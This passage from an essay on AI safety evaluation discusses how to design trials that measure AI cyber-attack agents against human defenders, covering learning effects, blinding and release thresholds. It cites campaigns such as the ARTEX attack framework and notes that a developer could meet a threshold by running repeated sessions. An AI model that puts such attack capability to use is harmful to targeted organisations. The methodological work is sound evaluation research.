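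The agents were probably tools for human operators, as in the previous year. The 2025 edition had about 240 participants and two cyber headquarters representing fictional nations. DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026) describes US airmen operating AI-driven cyber tools alongside Estonian colleagues, and quotes one of their officers on "tactical AI-assisted execution." *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025), by the exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky, also presents AI as something to integrate and experiment with. In a mixed trial, this setup would be the arm that pairs an AI with a human operator. On its own, it can't show what the AI added, because there is no matching group of operators without AI.

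Cyber Coalition, NATO's biggest cyber defence exercise, had some 1,800 participants and no AI attackers in late 2026. "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," one of its lead planners said in The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), which reports that security and ethical concerns hold the planners back. Adding AI attackers wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison, because each country adapts the attack scenarios to its own systems. Results can also differ between teams from the same country. Ireland entered two teams, and hackers briefly knocked out one team's simulated power grid but not the other's.

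### The missing trial

None of these exercises randomly assigned human and AI attackers to live human defenders, hid the attacker's type from the defenders, and also published the results for each type. The ARTEMIS study matched its attackers fairly well but had no real defence. The student competition had live defenders but no AI attackers working alone. Standoff hid the attacker's type but did not publish how the teams did against each. Companies and armed forces may have run such trials privately.

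Standoff would need the fewest changes. Positive Technologies already has human attackers, AI agents, a range and security teams willing to spend a day on it. To turn the next exercise into a trial, the company could randomize the order of the attacks, let teams stop live intrusions, record every intervention by its experts, and publish each team's results and guesses for every session.

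## Whether to remove learning and prior knowledge or to measure them

Anyone who ran the missing trial would still have to decide how to handle the defenders' learning and their knowledge of the attacker. Testers can try to remove both by using a fresh team for every session and hiding the attacker's type. Or they can let defenders learn, tell them what real defenders would know, and measure how much the attacker's results change.

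### What a single success rate leaves out

Suppose an AI agent attacks the same 20 teams four times each, and its success rate falls as they get to know it (the figures are invented):

| Encounter | Agent's success rate | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 50% | 55% |
| Third | 40% | 50% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |

The 60% is the first-contact result. The other rates are repeated-contact results, against defenders with one, two and three earlier encounters. The average of 45% is not the loss rate of any actual defender, because a team new to the agent loses 60% of the time and a team on its fourth encounter loses 30%. The average also depends on how many rounds the testers run. After two rounds, they would have reported 55% for the same agent and teams.

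An average can also hide which of two attackers is more dangerous. If a human red team succeeded in 45% of sessions at every encounter, its average would equal the agent's, but the agent's success rate would be 15 percentage points higher than the red team's at the first encounter and 15 points lower at the fourth.

Surgical researchers have a similar problem, because surgeons tend to get worse results while they are still learning a new operation. Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, use a hypothetical example in which the new operation looks worse than the old one, equal to it or better, depending only on how many patients have an experienced surgeon. That mix changes as surgeons practise, so an average from the trial may be out of date by the time hospitals adopt the operation. Corrigan and colleagues recommend estimating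 the difference between the operations at each level of experience instead.

The invented agent's overall success rate also depends on how many times the organisations it attacks have met it before. If 70% are meeting it for the first time, 20% for the second and 10% for the third, it succeeds 56% of the time. If the shares from first to fourth encounter are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it succeeds 40% of the time. Readers need the four separate rates to work out the figure for their own mix, and they can't recover those rates from the 45%.

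When testers report a success rate, they should also report how many attack runs the defenders had already faced. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* similarly recommends that device trials quantify their staff's earlier experience. Testers should also state what they told the defenders and which version of the agent they used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

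### The case for removing both influences

The simplest argument for fresh, blinded defenders is that the test is meant to measure the agent. If the defenders improve, the agent's success rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. Critics of surgical trials make a similar complaint. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* describes a trial of two operations for stomach cancer that found more complications with the newer one. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning the newer operation, so the trial hadn't shown its true performance.

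Some surgical researchers deal with learning effects by admitting only surgeons who have finished learning the procedure. With defenders, it is easier to use teams that have no experience with the agent, because nobody can say when a team has finished learning an agent that behaves differently each time. Knowing whether the attacker is an AI can also distort the comparison. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that people who know which treatment a patient is getting may add other treatments. Similarly, a defending team may plant bait because it expects an AI.

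Supporters of using fresh defenders can also point out that many victims meet an attacker unprepared. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The group moved on when it met strong defences. Few of its victims would have had a chance to learn its habits from earlier attacks. However, people directed this campaign, so it isn't a pure example of an AI attacker.

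The first encounters can also be the most dangerous. The US Air Force lost about 1,737 aircraft in combat in the Vietnam War, and according to Byrnes's *Red Flag*, a study found that the first ten combat sorties were the most dangerous for aircrews. An average over all sorties would have understated the risk to a new crew. Some of the later improvement may have come from weaker crews being shot down early.

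The last argument is that practice on a range may not help on a real network. This is conjecture, because there seems to be no published study of whether it does. The Air Force assumed that practice would carry over when it responded to its Vietnam losses with Red Flag. In this exercise, student crews fight pilots who specialise in playing the enemy, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *40 years of red flag at nellis*. Creating the exercise doesn't show that the assumption was right. Even if practice does carry over, it helps only the teams that have had it, so the argument for fresh defenders would still hold for everyone else.

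### The case for measuring them

Defenders may face a popular agent repeatedly. In the summer of 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools. By November the FBI was warning that many different groups were using it. The developer withdrew the program in October, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it keeps spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. A bank could face ARTEX from several unconnected criminals in one year, so its performance in the fourth encounter would matter as much as in the first.

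Defenders also learn from one another. The FBI's warning included technical traces of ARTEX attacks, and a researcher published free detection rules, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. A team that has studied this material has some prior knowledge of the attacker, even if it has never been attacked. The material may still teach less than a real encounter. In the campaign against network devices, AWS warns that lists of known traces are of limited help because the attackers used tools that legitimate security testers also use.

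Many defenders will also suspect an AI from the start. In December the FBI began a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against AI-driven intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). Such warnings may lead people to suspect AI where there is none. The ARTEX alert came amid outages at Microsoft 365, US banks and other services, but Stanton (2026) stresses in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence links the outages to ARTEX.

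Blinding also makes a trial less like everyday conditions, and *Real-world evidence* argues that it seriously compromises trials meant to reflect ordinary medical care. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* accepts that, for many practical questions, placebo effects are part of how well a treatment works. It still recommends blinding patients when the evidence that a treatment works is inconsistent and the trial's aims allow it.

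This argument is weaker for defenders than for patients, because a patient in ordinary care usually knows which drug she is taking, while a security team rarely knows who or what is behind an intrusion. Telling every team that it faces an AI would tell them more than most real defenders know. Testers could instead give half the teams a public warning like the FBI's and tell the others nothing.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a list of questions for deciding whether to blind. One is whether knowing the treatment would change people's behaviour enough to affect the results. Nobody knows the answer for defenders, which is a good reason to measure the effect at least once before removing it.

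### An agent that attacks thousands of organisations once each

A first-contact result seems most clearly appropriate when an agent attacks each organisation only once. In October, attackers using ARTEX targeted the customers of one supplier, ConnectWise. iAfrica reports that they tried to get into more than 2,250 customer environments and that investigators identified at least 162 as compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack gave them access to all 2,250-plus. On either account, if the attacks came close together, most customers would have had no time to learn from one another.

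In a slower campaign, defenders can warn each other. Suppose an agent with a 60% first-contact rate attacks 1,000 organisations in turn. After the first 200, a warning goes out that helps as much as one earlier encounter, so the rate falls to 50%. The agent succeeds against 120 of the first 200 and 400 of the remaining 800, or 520 in all, compared with the 600 expected from the first-contact rate alone.

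An attacker that moves on from strong defences also ends up with mostly weakly defended victims, many of which may have nobody watching the network. For those unwatched victims, even a first-contact result against a live team overstates how well they would resist an attack. The best guide would be a run with no defender, like the ones Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made on each scenario before adding a defending agent.

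### A model that changes every few months

What defenders learn about an agent loses value when a new model replaces the old one. Suppose the model in the invented example changes after every second encounter, and nothing learned about the old model helps against the new one. The success rate would then be 60%, 50%, 60%, 50%, and the 40% and 30% results would occur only in the test.

Models change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a range that both Astra models solved in every completed run. A trial with four sessions a month apart takes at least three months, so the result from the fourth encounter may apply to an agent that attackers no longer use.

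The model can also change during a study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which beginners worked on biology questions with the help of AI models. The researchers let participants use the new model to keep conditions realistic, and only 11% did, with no significant effect on the results. In a series of attack runs, though, a new model could undo some of the defenders' learning, and testers might mistake this for a team getting worse. Testers should keep the same model throughout, even though it will be somewhat old by the end.

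But some of what defenders learn stays useful after attackers change models. ARTEX has no model of its own and can work with many, so defenders may still recognise it by its harness after the model changes. Attackers can also keep using old models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can withdraw the copies. According to the FBI, attackers running ARTEX mostly use cheap models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

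Most surgical researchers avoid this problem by waiting until an operation has stopped changing before they run a trial, as Corrigan and colleagues explain. AI agents may never stop changing, so testers can at best measure how much learning carries over to a new model, by comparing how experienced and fresh teams perform against it.

### An agent that learns from failed attempts

"First contact" usually means that the defenders haven't faced the attacker before, but the attacker may already have experience. On Zero Energy, the agents combined what they learned across systems during a run, but AISI's test didn't cover learning from one run to the next. If an agent kept its notes after attacking 50 companies, it would have plenty of practice when it attacked the 51st, whose defenders had never faced it. A test with a reset agent and a new team would then understate the danger.

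Notes don't always make an attacker better. The group that attacked the network devices recorded its failures, such as patched software and closed ports, but it couldn't adapt when conditions differed from its AI-written plans. A more capable agent might use the same notes better.

Testers can let an agent gain experience without exposing human defenders to it. They can have it attack other practice networks guarded by software, save its notes, and then test it against a human team that has never faced it. They should report the result with how many times the team had already faced the agent and how many runs the agent had already done.

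### What each choice does to a safety decision

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra restrictions only if it succeeds in fewer than half of its attacks on defended networks. The invented agent fails this test on its first-contact success rate of 60% but passes on its four-encounter average of 45%. The developer could bring the average under the limit by running more sessions with the same teams. A safety threshold should therefore state how many times the defenders have faced the attacker, and the developer should commit to that number before testing.

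A figure from practised defenders can understate the danger to unprepared organisations. In the example, a regulator that saw only the 30% would expect 300 successful attacks on 1,000 companies, when companies new to the agent would suffer 600. Overstating the danger can also do harm. If they saw only the 60% from novices, a bank with an experienced security team might spend money on the wrong defences, or a developer might withhold a model that defenders could have used to find their own weaknesses.

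Zero Energy had no live defenders, so its results may overstate the danger to a company with a capable security team. They may also understate the danger to a company with a poorly secured network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Tests of whether AI helps people do dangerous things tend to err towards the highest plausible risk. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, believed that participants in such tests should be trained in AI tools or already familiar with them. Practice raises the measured risk in these tests because the participants play potential attackers, but it lowers the measured risk when the participants are defenders, so the same caution favours using teams that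 have not faced earlier runs.

One trial can measure both the first-contact result and how it changes with experience if every team starts without having met the attacker and then returns for later sessions. The first-contact estimate may be imprecise, though. With 20 teams, a rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%, and later sessions don't narrow it unless testers assume a pattern, such as a steady fall in the rate from one encounter to the next.

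Corrigan and colleagues suggest improving precision by recruiting people with particular levels of experience and balancing those levels between the groups. Testers can randomly assign how many earlier sessions each defending team gets, which hospitals usually can't do with surgeons' experience.

A decision needs more caution when the developer can't reverse it. A company can add restrictions to a model it offers only through its own servers if attacks turn out worse than expected, but it can't recall published weights. The safest basis for a decision to publish weights is the highest attack success rate from any realistic condition. That will usually be the rate at first contact, but not if the agent learns faster than the defenders or if earlier encounters have taught the defenders to expect the wrong thing.
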